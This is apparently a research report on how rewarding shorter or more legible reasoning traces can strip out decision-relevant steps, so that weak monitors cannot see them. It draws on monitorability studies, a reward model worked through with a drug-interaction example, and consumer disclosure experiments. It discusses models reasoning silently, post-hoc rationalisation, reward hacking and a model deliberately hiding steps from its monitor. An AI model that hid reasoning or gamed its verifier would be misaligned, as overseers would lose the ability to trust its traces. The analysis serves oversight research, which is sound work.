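# When training for simpler reasoning traces removes the steps that matter

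## Reasoning traces, weak monitors and what it means to be legible

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. On a competition mathematics problem, the model might try one method, reach a contradiction, and go back to try another. People and other AI models read traces to check how a model reached its answer and whether it did anything it shouldn't have. Traces can run to thousands of words, so developers have reasons to train models to write shorter and plainer ones. But a model could learn to do this by leaving out the hard steps that the answer depends on.

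### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has written, so the model can use its reasoning trace as scratch paper. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this scratch paper matters in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. While the model computes a single token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers and cannot go back down. To use a late result in another round of computation, the model has to write it out and read it back in. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace. Only some of the reasoning has to appear there, though, and the rest can stay in the model's activations, the internal numbers that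 a reader of the trace doesn't see.

Models first learn to write step by step from human text, and reinforcement learning then reshapes that writing. In the usual version, developers give the model problems with checkable answers and let it write many attempts. A program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the kinds of text that led to right answers more likely. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that the reward depends largely on the final answer. Training therefore does not penalize wrong turns or skipped steps if the model still reaches the right answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) adds that this standard training does not directly reward traces for being easy to monitor, and that monitorability often plateaus or declines during long training runs.

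Developers can also train the trace directly by rewarding the model for shorter traces (a length penalty), valid steps, a certain style, or a good score from a second model that checks the work. Korbak and colleagues warn that this may make the trace a worse record of how the model decides, and that a length penalty in particular could lead a model to cut important steps. Training the answers to please a reader can change the traces too, because the same weights often produce both.

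### Who reads traces

A monitor is a person or model that reads a trace to judge whether the answer or behaviour is acceptable. Models now do most of this reading. AI monitors already track other AI systems during training, evaluation and deployment, at companies, outside organisations and governments, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a post from METR, an independent group that tests AI models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic, which runs from probes on the model's activations to a reviewer model, then automated investigation and finally a human response. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says such oversight should catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

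Researchers also read traces to find out whether a test was broken or whether the model detected that it was being tested. Users read them to decide how far to trust an answer. Developers train smaller models on the traces of larger ones, so the smaller models are also readers in a sense.

A monitor is weak if it is less capable than the model it reads or has little time. Not every monitor is less capable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. But a small model costs less to run on every trace, and a developer has no stronger model of its own to check its most capable one. Hardly any person has time to read what a reasoning model can write in an afternoon.

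The amount a monitor can find in a trace is also changing for reasons unrelated to any wish for simplicity. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests, some faster than the team had expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well models reason without a trace and how far they can control what their traces contain. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the journalist Constantin (2026) reported safety researchers' view that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. A reward for brevity is therefore only one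 possible reason that a newer model writes a shorter trace.

### Why anyone wants simpler traces

The most obvious reason to train for shorter reasoning traces is that every token takes computation and time to produce, and a monitor then has to process it. Trace length varies widely between models. Among the twelve open models that Roytburg and colleagues compared, Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per trace and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716.

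Readers also get lost in reasoning traces. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users of reasoning models an example trace that contained errors, and asked them to understand it, find the faulty steps and work out what had caused them. Many called such traces too long, repetitive and badly organised. Several could not connect premises to conclusions once the model had started correcting itself or branching off. They wanted something more concise, with the assumptions and turning points highlighted. One also complained of missing text, saying that some steps "make abrupt jumps". An online survey of nine people about one trace is thin evidence, and the researchers ran it to design a tool of their own. Still, these users wanted a trace that kept the turning points and dropped the rest, and rewarding brevity does not ensure that the turning points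 are kept.

A larger study shows how easily readers can mistake a smooth text for a complete one. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) recruited 100 people in four groups of 25 and showed each group a different kind of trace for the same five questions. One group read raw traces from the model DeepSeek R1. Another read summaries of such traces, written by a second model that was told to stay below 100 words. On a five-point scale, the raw traces scored 4.65 for mental demand and the summaries 2.87. When participants rated the statement that the reasoning had no major gaps or missing steps, the raw traces scored 3.33 and the summaries 4.54. A short summary almost certainly contains fewer steps than the long trace it condenses, yet its readers noticed fewer gaps, although no participant saw both versions. The omissions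 may have been harmless here, since the questions needed only one or two facts from a passage and the summaries may have kept them. But a person who reads only the summary has little basis for judging what it leaves out.

The third reason is weak monitors. Roytburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which wordy traces made weak models worse at oversight. They also give an extreme example of why brevity shouldn't be the goal. A trace that consists only of "the answer is 5" is very short and has no repetition or backtracking, but it shows no work.

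### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Researchers use three words for what makes a trace good to read, but not always consistently. This report defines them as follows.

- Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check the trace.
- Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects what actually determines the model's answer.
- Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a specified property of the model's behaviour from the trace.

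Faithfulness depends only on the trace and the model. The other two depend on who is reading, and monitorability also depends on what the reader is looking for.

An invented case shows how they come apart. A pharmacy uses a model to screen prescriptions. The monitor sees only the trace and the answer, and its job is to catch the model ignoring a warning in a patient's file. The model writes:

> The patient weighs 60 kg. The daily limit is 10 mg per kg, which comes to 600 mg. I check that 60 times 10 is 600. The last kidney test was low, which would halve the limit to 300 mg, but that test is eleven months old, so I will set it aside. The prescription is for 500 mg a day, which is under 600 mg, so I approve it.

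Suppose setting the kidney test aside actually led to the approval. Then this trace has all three properties. It is easy to follow, it reflects the real reason for the approval, and the monitor can see that the model dropped a warning.

Removing the sentence about the kidney test, and changing nothing else, makes the trace easier to read, and every remaining line is true and simple to check. The trace is legible, but it no longer reflects what determined the answer, and the monitor has no error to find.

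Or the model might write "60×10=600; eGFR↓ → ½, t−11m, drop; 500<600 ✓". This has the same content as the full version, so the trace is faithful. A pharmacist would recognise eGFR as a measure of kidney function and could work out the rest. If a small monitoring model cannot do the same, the line is not legible to it and does not help it find the ignored warning.

A trace can be monitorable without being legible or faithful. Suppose a trace reads "Fine, weight fine, the patient prefers tablets, fine, fine, approve", and the developers have noticed that this model repeats the word "fine" whenever it ignores a warning and hardly ever otherwise. A monitor that counts the word will catch the behaviour reliably, even though nobody could follow the text as an argument and the patient's preference for tablets played no part in the decision.

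Experiments have produced milder versions of these splits. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model grade traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility measures only whether a person can follow the text, while coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. To test the grader, they damaged good traces on hard questions, in one condition by having a model find and delete an important step. Coverage scores fell but legibility scores often stayed high, so a developer who tracked only legibility could have missed the deletion.

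Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked at the other pair, faithfulness and monitorability. In one study, models examined computer code for security flaws. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal tied to the step of spotting a flaw, the main model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed randomly chosen signals. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected computation the model used to reach its verdict. A jury of three other models then graded the analyses, given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. Its grades were exactly right 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. It also unanimously accepted one analysis whose account of the flaw was technically impossible.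 In a second study, a monitor correctly detected when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the trace was faithful.

### Decision-relevant steps

A step is decision-relevant if seeing it would change an informed reader's verdict on the answer. The sentence about the kidney test is one such step, because a pharmacist who read it would phone to question the prescription instead of approving it. Omission is the absence of a decision-relevant step from a trace, whatever the cause. The model may have learned to leave the step out, or it may have done the step in its activations and never needed to write it down.

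Length and difficulty are both poor guides to relevance. The model could have spent forty lines rechecking that 60 times 10 is 600 without giving the pharmacist any reason to change her mind. A page of intricate chemistry about an interaction with a drug the patient doesn't take would be hard to follow and make no difference either. The kidney sentence matters even though it is short and any adult can understand it. Hard steps are often the relevant ones, but this has to be checked case by case.

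Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from the text which steps count. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step on the model's own answer. They stopped a trace at every step, let the model finish it 50 times from that point, and counted how often it arrived at the same final answer as before. The effect of a step *a*, taken after the text *s*, is then

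$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where *V* is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and *Q* the chance after it. In one geometry problem the model twice wrote a sentence wondering whether it had made a mistake. The first changed nothing. The second, in almost the same words, uncovered a sign error that the model had already made in placing one point, and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

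Few steps had a clear effect, defined as a shift of more than ten percentage points. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, they made up 1.8% of steps with extended thinking off and fewer with it on. Du and colleagues asked models to pick out these steps from the text, and the models did badly. Special training helped a good deal when the answer was wrong, but when it was right, the trained models reached only 10 to 20% of the highest score possible given the measurement noise.

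Du and colleagues measured which steps affect the model, and these may not be the decision-relevant steps, which are the ones that affect the reader. For example, a strong model may be sure to reach the right answer from any point in its trace, so no single step changes its chances, but a reader who wants to check the logic still needs the steps. The experiments also used small models and mostly mathematics. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove padding by eye or by asking another model to do it.

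### The question

Text is padding if an informed reader could reach the same verdict without it and check that verdict just as well. Pressure for easy reading may remove a share *d* of the decision-relevant steps and a share *p* of the padding. Good editing would keep *d* near zero while *p* rises. The concern is that *d* will be larger than *p*.

The case in between can still remove steps that matter. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, of which two are decision-relevant and the rest are padding, and half of the steps are cut at random. Then *d* and *p* are equal on average, but the chance of losing at least one of the two decision-relevant steps is about 75%. A shorter trace or a better readability score is therefore little evidence by itself that the steps that matter were kept. The same is true of an unchanged rate of correct answers, since the model may have carried out a missing step without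 writing it, so an experiment has to check which steps were removed.

Consumer law has dealt with an older form of this problem. Few customers read the many pages of a loan agreement, card contract or privacy policy, so lawmakers in many countries require simplified disclosure, a notice that is shorter, plainer or more standard than the full document. Sometimes the notice is a summary box with the key terms. It has room for only some of the terms, so somebody has to choose which to include. Leaving out a fee is like leaving out the kidney test, because the page becomes easier to read but a customer who knew about the fee might not have signed.

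## How a reward for easy reading can remove a hard step

Training determines which steps a reasoning trace leaves out, as a by-product of what the developers reward. Nobody chooses those steps, whereas a person decides which terms to leave out of a lender's summary box. The model of this process below is an illustration with invented numbers, but it shows how training can remove a step that a reader needs.

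### When a step pays for itself

Suppose developers reward a model for three things: a correct answer, which earns 1 point, a short trace, and a good score from a verifier. A verifier is a monitor whose score counts towards the reward in training. Writing a particular step then changes the expected reward in three ways:

- It raises the chance of a correct answer by *a*.
- It changes the verifier's score by *v*, once that score has the weight that the developers give it.
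- It makes the trace longer, which costs *c*.

Training makes the step more common if

$$a + v - c > 0$$

and less common if the sum is below zero. How much the step matters to the person overseeing the model appears nowhere in the sum. It can affect the outcome only through *v*, if the verifier happens to reward what the overseer needs.

Suppose a model that answers medical questions is asked about a patient with a chest infection who is allergic to penicillin and takes colchicine for gout. For most patients with this allergy, the model recommends the antibiotic clarithromycin. But clarithromycin slows the body's removal of colchicine, and the combination can be fatal. Azithromycin, a related antibiotic, is much safer for this patient. One step in the model's trace checks for this interaction, and another works out the dose.

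Suppose a rare interaction like this decides the answer in one training question out of 100, and writing the check corrects that answer. Then *a* is 0.01. The verifier, a small model with little pharmacology knowledge, can't evaluate the claim about colchicine and lowers the trace's score, so *v* is −0.05. With a length penalty of 0.02, the total is −0.06, so training removes the check. The dose calculation helps with many more questions, and the verifier can redo the arithmetic, so that step stays.

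| Step and reward | *a* | *v* | *c* | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose calculation | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | stays |
| Interaction check | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.06 | goes |
| Interaction check, no length penalty | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.04 | goes |
| Interaction check, no verifier | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.01 | goes |
| Interaction check, verifier expects it | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | stays |

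With these numbers, the check survives training if the verifier has learned to mark down answers that omit it, perhaps because developers trained the verifier on answers it had wrongly approved before. Dropping only the length penalty or only the verifier doesn't preserve the check. Even a verifier trained this way scores the text, so if it gives the same credit for "I checked for interactions and found none", the model can learn to write that sentence without checking anything.

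The average of −0.06 combines two kinds of question. Including the check lowers an attempt's reward by 0.07 in 99 questions out of 100 and raises it by 0.93 in the remaining one. Writing the check only where it matters would be good editing, but the model can identify those questions only by recognising the interaction, which requires doing the check.

A lost step can also be slow to come back. Let *p* be the probability that the model writes the check. In the simplest form of this training, where the model either writes the step or doesn't, the average push on the log-odds of writing it is proportional to

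$$p(1-p)(a+v-c)$$

If the developers replace the verifier once *p* has fallen to 1%, the push to restore the check is about 25 times weaker than at 50%. The model rarely writes the check, so training has few chances to reward it.

The model can lose this step without intending to deceive anyone, and without any information that a verifier exists or that anyone would notice the missing check. If it writes the step in some attempts and leaves it out of others, the reward reinforces the attempts without it. Korbak and colleagues note that the traces of misbehaving models often contain phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that looks for such phrases would find nothing here, because there was no plan to hide anything. A model that reasons about its monitor might drop the same step on purpose, but that is a different cause and would need separate evidence.

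The sum treats each step as having a separate, fixed effect, but real steps depend on one another and a verifier reads the whole trace. The value of *a* can also change during training, because a model can learn to manage without writing out steps it once had to write.

### Three omissions that look alike

Suppose the trained model now writes a trace that never mentions the interaction with colchicine. There are three possible explanations:

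- The model did the check without writing it. It recommends azithromycin because of the colchicine, but the trace doesn't explain the choice.
- The model did not do the check. It recommends clarithromycin, and the patient is in danger.
- An easier reason replaced the check. The model recommends azithromycin because of the colchicine, but writes that it chose this drug because the patient need take it only once a day.

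The last case is post-hoc rationalisation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes this as plausible reasoning that a model produces after settling on an answer, and that plays no part in the decision.

A pharmacist would spot the dangerous recommendation, but a weak monitor that doesn't know about the interaction would see only three tidy traces. Even a correct recommendation is little evidence that the model considered the colchicine, because a model that always recommends azithromycin would also be right for this patient.

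Under these rewards, what the model leaves out probably depends on whether it can do the check silently. If it can, it gets the extra 0.01 in accuracy and avoids the 0.07 penalty for writing the check, so its reward is higher than if it wrote the check or skipped it. Giving an easier reason raises the reward further if the verifier's score for it outweighs the penalty for its length. If the model can't do the check without writing it, it will probably skip the check altogether.

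Reading more traces won't show which of these happened. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) explains that a reason that produced an answer and a reason invented afterwards can fit the same observed data. Researchers therefore have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

The simplest test is a set of questions whose answers depend on a rare interaction. A model that has stopped checking for such interactions will get many of these wrong, even though its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, given the numbers above.

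Removing colchicine from the patient's file tests whether the drug affects the answer. If the model goes back to recommending clarithromycin, the colchicine had led it to choose azithromycin, whatever reason the trace gave. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, based their experiments on this kind of test. They deleted one fact from a question, sampled many traces with and without it, and compared how often the model reached the target answer. They also made models answer without a trace. If a model still chose azithromycin under that condition, and went back to clarithromycin once the colchicine was removed, this would show that it could do the check without writing it out.

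Researchers can edit the trace to test whether an easier reason has replaced the check. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes replacing one step with a contradictory one and letting the model continue from there. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses a similar method, inserting a hint into the trace and measuring whether the answer changes. In this example, a researcher could change the trace so that both antibiotics come as one tablet a day. If the model still recommends azithromycin, convenience probably didn't determine its recommendation.

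*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, reports a case in which researchers replaced written steps with placeholders and could still recover the missing steps from the model's deeper layers. Recovering a step this way doesn't show that the model used it, because a step can be present in the activations without affecting the answer.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had this difficulty with the carried 1 in addition. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, could detect whether a column had received a carry. Dalton then tried to switch the carry inside the model, which should have changed only one digit of the answer. In the fully trained model, one method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and another never did. Dalton notes that the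 methods may have targeted the wrong part of the computation. Still, a probe that finds the colchicine interaction in a model's activations would not by itself show that the interaction changed the recommendation.

These tests are also limited as a way to judge a particular answer. Bürger and colleagues point out that their comparison applies to a set of traces and cannot show whether the deleted fact influenced any single one. A developer could learn that its model often leaves out interactions and still not know whether the model did so for a particular patient.

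### Paying for the measured part of a job

Economists have studied a similar problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

In their mathematical version, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α for each unit of measured output. The best rate is

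$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The *C* terms describe how the worker's cost of effort rises, and *C*₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of more work on the other. *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

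If time spent on one task leaves the worker less time for the other, *C*₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller, because paying for the measured task draws effort away from the other. The best bonus is larger if work on one task makes the other easier, in which case *C*₁₂ is negative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse the case of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that unmeasured care, the best contract of this type has no bonus, because any bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put all effort into speed.

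The result requires pay to be a linear function of measured performance. How hard the builder finds the work must depend only on total effort, with each extra hour harder than the last. The builder must also be willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner wishes. The result doesn't require risk aversion.

Training measures whether the model gets the answer right and writes something the verifier scores highly. It doesn't measure whether the model shows the overseer a hard step. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to leave the trace out of the reward and score only the answer. That works if the model writes its reasoning down anyway. Korbak and colleagues say models may do so even where they don't strictly need to, much as the builder does some work without a bonus, but nothing guarantees that this tendency will last.

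The comparison is loose in other ways. A model receives no wage, and a developer can read every word it writes and lacks only a measure of which words matter. The form of the length penalty also determines whether keeping one step leaves less room for another. If every token adds the same penalty, keeping the interaction check takes nothing away from the dose calculation. Under a fixed limit on tokens, keeping the check leaves fewer tokens for the calculation, much as time spent on one task leaves a worker fewer hours for another.

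Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask result to trained AI systems. They assume that an evaluation measures only some aspects of quality and that the system has limited resources to divide among them all. If the true value of an aspect is *w* and its weight in the evaluation is *r*, then the system behaves as if the aspect were worth

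$$\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w$$

when the evaluation measures it, and only (1−λ)*w* when it doesn't. Here λ is the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the system then puts no more effort into any unmeasured aspect than the designer would want, and usually less.

The argument doesn't require the system to literally calculate these values, only to behave as if it did, which is another reason why intent isn't needed. But most of the conclusion is already in the assumed weights. The proof shows the direction of the loss, and its size depends on λ, which a developer would have to estimate by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation.

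### Steps the model has to write

If the model must write a step to reach the right answer, rewarding right answers also rewards writing the step. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the two tasks are complements. Suppose leaving out one line of a long calculation lowers the chance of a correct answer by 40 percentage points, so *a* is 0.40. With the same length penalty as before, the verifier would have to deduct more than 0.38 from the reward before training removed the line.

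The main argument for expecting important steps to survive starts from the point that a Transformer has to write out any long enough chain of dependent steps. Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand this writing by default, and that many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, would probably require such long reasoning. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak says that research from METR and Google DeepMind suggests reasoning traces are more faithful on harder tasks.

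Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on how much a model could do without writing. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. Counting every token as readable, they calculated upper limits of 4,490 operations for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for the larger Gemma 3 27B. For a Transformer with *L* layers, activations of size *D* and a text of *T* tokens, the depth grows in proportion to

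$$L(\log T + \log D)$$

Making the text much longer therefore adds little depth. If the model passed activations instead of words from one round to the next, its depth would be multiplied by the number of rounds. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure and finds that depth has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. It warns that designs that reason in activations could increase depth greatly.

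These limits support the claim that very long reasoning has to pass through the trace, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular step must. Thousands of operations may allow a good deal of silent reasoning, and we can't tell from an upper limit how much of that capacity a given model has learned to use. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet the safety researchers in Constantin's report believed that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, so a model may be able to do more silent reasoning without much extra depth.

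Sheffield and colleagues also designed their measure so that ordinary training after the first stage doesn't change its value. A developer could add a length penalty aggressive enough to make the traces illegible, and the measured depth would stay the same.

How much a trace helps a model also depends on the task. When Dalton let the fully trained model write out its additions, accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points on the problems it finished both with and without written steps. At two earlier stages of training, the gain was not statistically significant. If a whole trace adds so little accuracy, most of its steps can't add much to the reward.

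Bürger and colleagues found a more serious gap in the argument. They gave models hard diagnosis problems, including one set with ten thyroid conditions and 22 facts about each patient, and kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace. If *p*₁ is the rate of correct answers with a fact in the question and *p*₀ the rate without it, then at least

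$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct answers depended on that fact. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average. Another entry in the patient's record, labelled "query on thyroxine", influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either one as a reason, even though the model needed a trace to reach the diagnosis.

Perhaps the model needed writing only for other parts of the reasoning, such as converting the laboratory values, and took account of the patient's sex silently at the end. To test this, the researchers took traces written without the fact and added it only when the model had settled on its answer. The late addition had about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have worked through the written reasoning, without the model ever stating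 it.

The result shows that a model can need its trace and still leave out of it something that changed the answer. It isn't evidence that a reward for easy reading causes omissions, because the researchers didn't train any of the models to write shorter or simpler traces. They also studied only harmless behaviour, in models of at most 31 billion parameters.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive tokens mainly on what the monitor is meant to detect. That condition would protect a long derivation, which is hard for both the model and the reader, but not the colchicine check, which is hard only for the reader. A large model may recall the interaction as a single fact without needing to write it down, while a small verifier may never have learned it.

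## What short disclosures and summary boxes do for readers

Anyone can compare a summary box with the contract and see which terms are missing, whereas it is hard to find out which steps training has removed from a reasoning trace. Researchers can also give some people the long version and others the short version, then compare what the two groups understand and do. These experiments can show how a shorter text affects its readers, but not how training changes a trace.

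The best-known boxes are for credit cards. US law requires card offers to include a standard table of interest rates and main fees, called the Schumer box after Charles Schumer, who sponsored the law. British card issuers use a similar table, called a summary box. The same items appear in the same format on every offer, so a customer can compare two cards without reading both agreements.

Experiments on such documents measure comprehension, choice, or both. Comprehension is whether readers can correctly answer questions about the terms, and choice is what they then do, such as which card they take or how much they borrow. A customer may know that a card charges 30% interest and borrow on it anyway, or may pick the cheaper card because a friend has one, without understanding either offer. For the monitor of a reasoning model, comprehension would mean being able to restate the trace, and choice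 would mean approving or rejecting the answer. Choice is the closer match for decision-relevant steps, but most of the experiments below that found a benefit measured only comprehension.

### Less reading, same choices

A mutual fund pools money from many investors. In the United States, the company that runs it must publish a prospectus, which is sometimes hundreds of pages long. In 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, proposed letting companies instead send investors a Summary Prospectus of two to four pages, covering the fund's objectives, fees, main risks and past returns.

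Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?*, tested the proposal on 186 non-faculty Harvard employees. Each person divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. The researchers later paid each person 0.1% of the value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100. A third of the participants received the full prospectuses, a third received only the summaries, and a third received the summaries and could ask for the full versions, though few did.

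People with the summaries took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 31.2 minutes for people with the full prospectuses. The two groups chose funds with similar fees and similar past returns, and felt about equally confident in their choices.

The experiment also included a decision with a clearly right answer. Many of the funds charged a sales load, a fee that investors pay once when they buy or sell. A load matters much more to someone who will sell soon, and half of the participants had an investment period of only one month. Suppose one fund has a 2% load and another has none, and they are otherwise alike. Over a year, the first fund must grow by a factor about 1.02 times that of the second to make up for its load. Over one month, its growth would have to be so fast that the ratio over a full year would be

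$$\left(\frac{1}{0.98}\right)^{12} \approx 1.27$$

No investor could reasonably expect that, so people investing for one month should have chosen the lowest loads available. They paid an average load of 3.00%, two percentage points more than they needed to, and the summary didn't reduce the mistake.

The summary listed the fees, and people who read the full prospectus made the same mistake. When the researchers asked what had mattered to their choice, participants in every group ranked fees sixth out of eleven factors, behind past performance and the fund's objectives. They seem to have overlooked or misunderstood the loads in whichever document they had.

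The result is also only weak evidence that the summary did no harm. In the stock portfolios held for one month, people with summaries paid 0.24 percentage points more in total fees, with a standard error of 0.21. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 points less to 0.65 points more. Participants also had little reason to care about fees, because they received only a thousandth of the portfolio's value. Two extra percentage points on $100,000 is $2,000, but it cost them about $2.

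Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, found even less effect from simplifying privacy notices. They surveyed 1,484 US adults about risky sexual behaviour and varied the privacy notice people saw before answering (sample size from Wulf and Seizov, 2022, *How to improve consumers’ understanding of online legal information*). The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes six versions of one policy, which followed the usual advice on titles, examples, active language and layout to different degrees. A control group saw a blank screen. Simplifying the notice had little or no effect on what people understood, what they expected their rights to be, or how willing they were to share personal information.

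Chilton told the law school that the policy openly informed people that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies. Readers were pleased with this alarming policy, and so were the people who had seen a blank screen. All six notices stated the same policy, so this experiment has no omitted term to find either. The results suggest that better writing won't help people who barely read a notice. Ben-Shahar had argued before the study that such notices are useless, so he and Chilton circulated the paper to colleagues before collecting the data to avoid any suspicion that they had fitted the design to the result.

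Even careful reading may change little if people have already made up their minds. The law school also describes an experiment by Strahilevitz and Kugler, in which 1,441 Americans read extracts from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies. Some extracts explained a practice, such as the automated analysis of emails, while others were so vague that they had led to lawsuits. The participants seemed to read closely, but the wording made no measurable difference. Many believed they had agreed to practices they found intrusive, even after reading the vague version. They apparently relied on what they already assumed such companies could do. Similarly, a monitor that expects a competent model to check for drug interactions may conclude that the check took place even when the trace contains no sign of it.

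### When the key fact is on the page

A short notice could fail because it omits the fact that matters, or because the reader ignores that fact. Savings accounts help separate these explanations. Many British banks pay long-standing customers less interest than new ones on nearly identical accounts. A customer can often switch to the better rate at the same bank and keep the same account number, cash card and branches. The customer mainly needs to know that the better rate exists, which fits in one line.

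The UK's Financial Conduct Authority worked with five banks and other savings institutions to test ways of telling customers about better rates. *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* (Adams, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for more than 124,000 account holders. Switching would have earned them £123 on average in the first year. People who switched within the same bank said it took about 15 minutes.

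At one institution, the researchers put the information on the front page of customers' annual statements. Without it, about 2.6% of customers switched. Showing the best rate at their own bank raised this share by 2.9 percentage points. A version that also showed the best rates at competing banks raised it by only 1.8 points, so the extra information seems to have made the notice slightly less effective. A second institution put a similar box on the back of a letter about a coming rate cut. That box had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than one percentage point.

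The largest gain came from making it easier to act. At a third institution, every customer in the trial received a letter with the better rates. Half also received a pre-filled form that they only had to sign and return in a prepaid envelope. About 3% of customers switched with the letter alone, and 12% switched with the form. Both groups had the same facts, so missing information can't explain the difference.

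The researchers surveyed 761 customers from the first two trials. About 40% didn't remember the statement or letter at all, and most of those who did had skimmed it or stopped after the first page. In a later summary of the work, Adams and colleagues conclude that people ignore these notices because they expect switching to be slow and barely worthwhile.

These trials show that a decisive fact can be present, short and easy to understand without affecting most people's decisions. They can't show what is lost when a document is summarized, because they added a short box to existing mail and none of them shortened a document.

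*Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017) tested a short disclosure on credit card customers in Mexico. The study, run with a large bank, sampled 167,190 cards from the riskiest third of the bank's customers. The average interest rate was 44% a year, and only 3% of customers in an earlier survey claimed to know their exact rate. The bank sent 12,900 of the sampled cardholders a letter written only to tell them their own rate, with the important figures in type of around 50 points.

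Average debt was about 18,000 pesos. The letter changed it by −35 pesos in the first month and +14 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. It also didn't affect late payments or the number of people who closed their accounts. This is discouraging for the Schumer box, since the interest rate is one of its main entries, but the letter didn't test the box itself. The box is for people deciding whether to apply, and these customers already had the card and the debt. A borrower who learns that the rate is 44% may have no cheaper way to pay the balance.

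How a fact is presented also matters. Seira and colleagues describe an experiment by Bertrand and Morse with customers of US payday lenders, who make small, expensive loans until the borrower's next payday. A notice comparing the loan's annual percentage rate with that of other loans had no effect on later borrowing, but one showing how the cost added up in dollars reduced the likelihood of borrowing again by 5.4 percentage points. Borrowers would have to calculate the amount they would pay from an annual rate. A designer who checked only that the price was included would have considered the two notices equally good.

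### Summaries that readers understood

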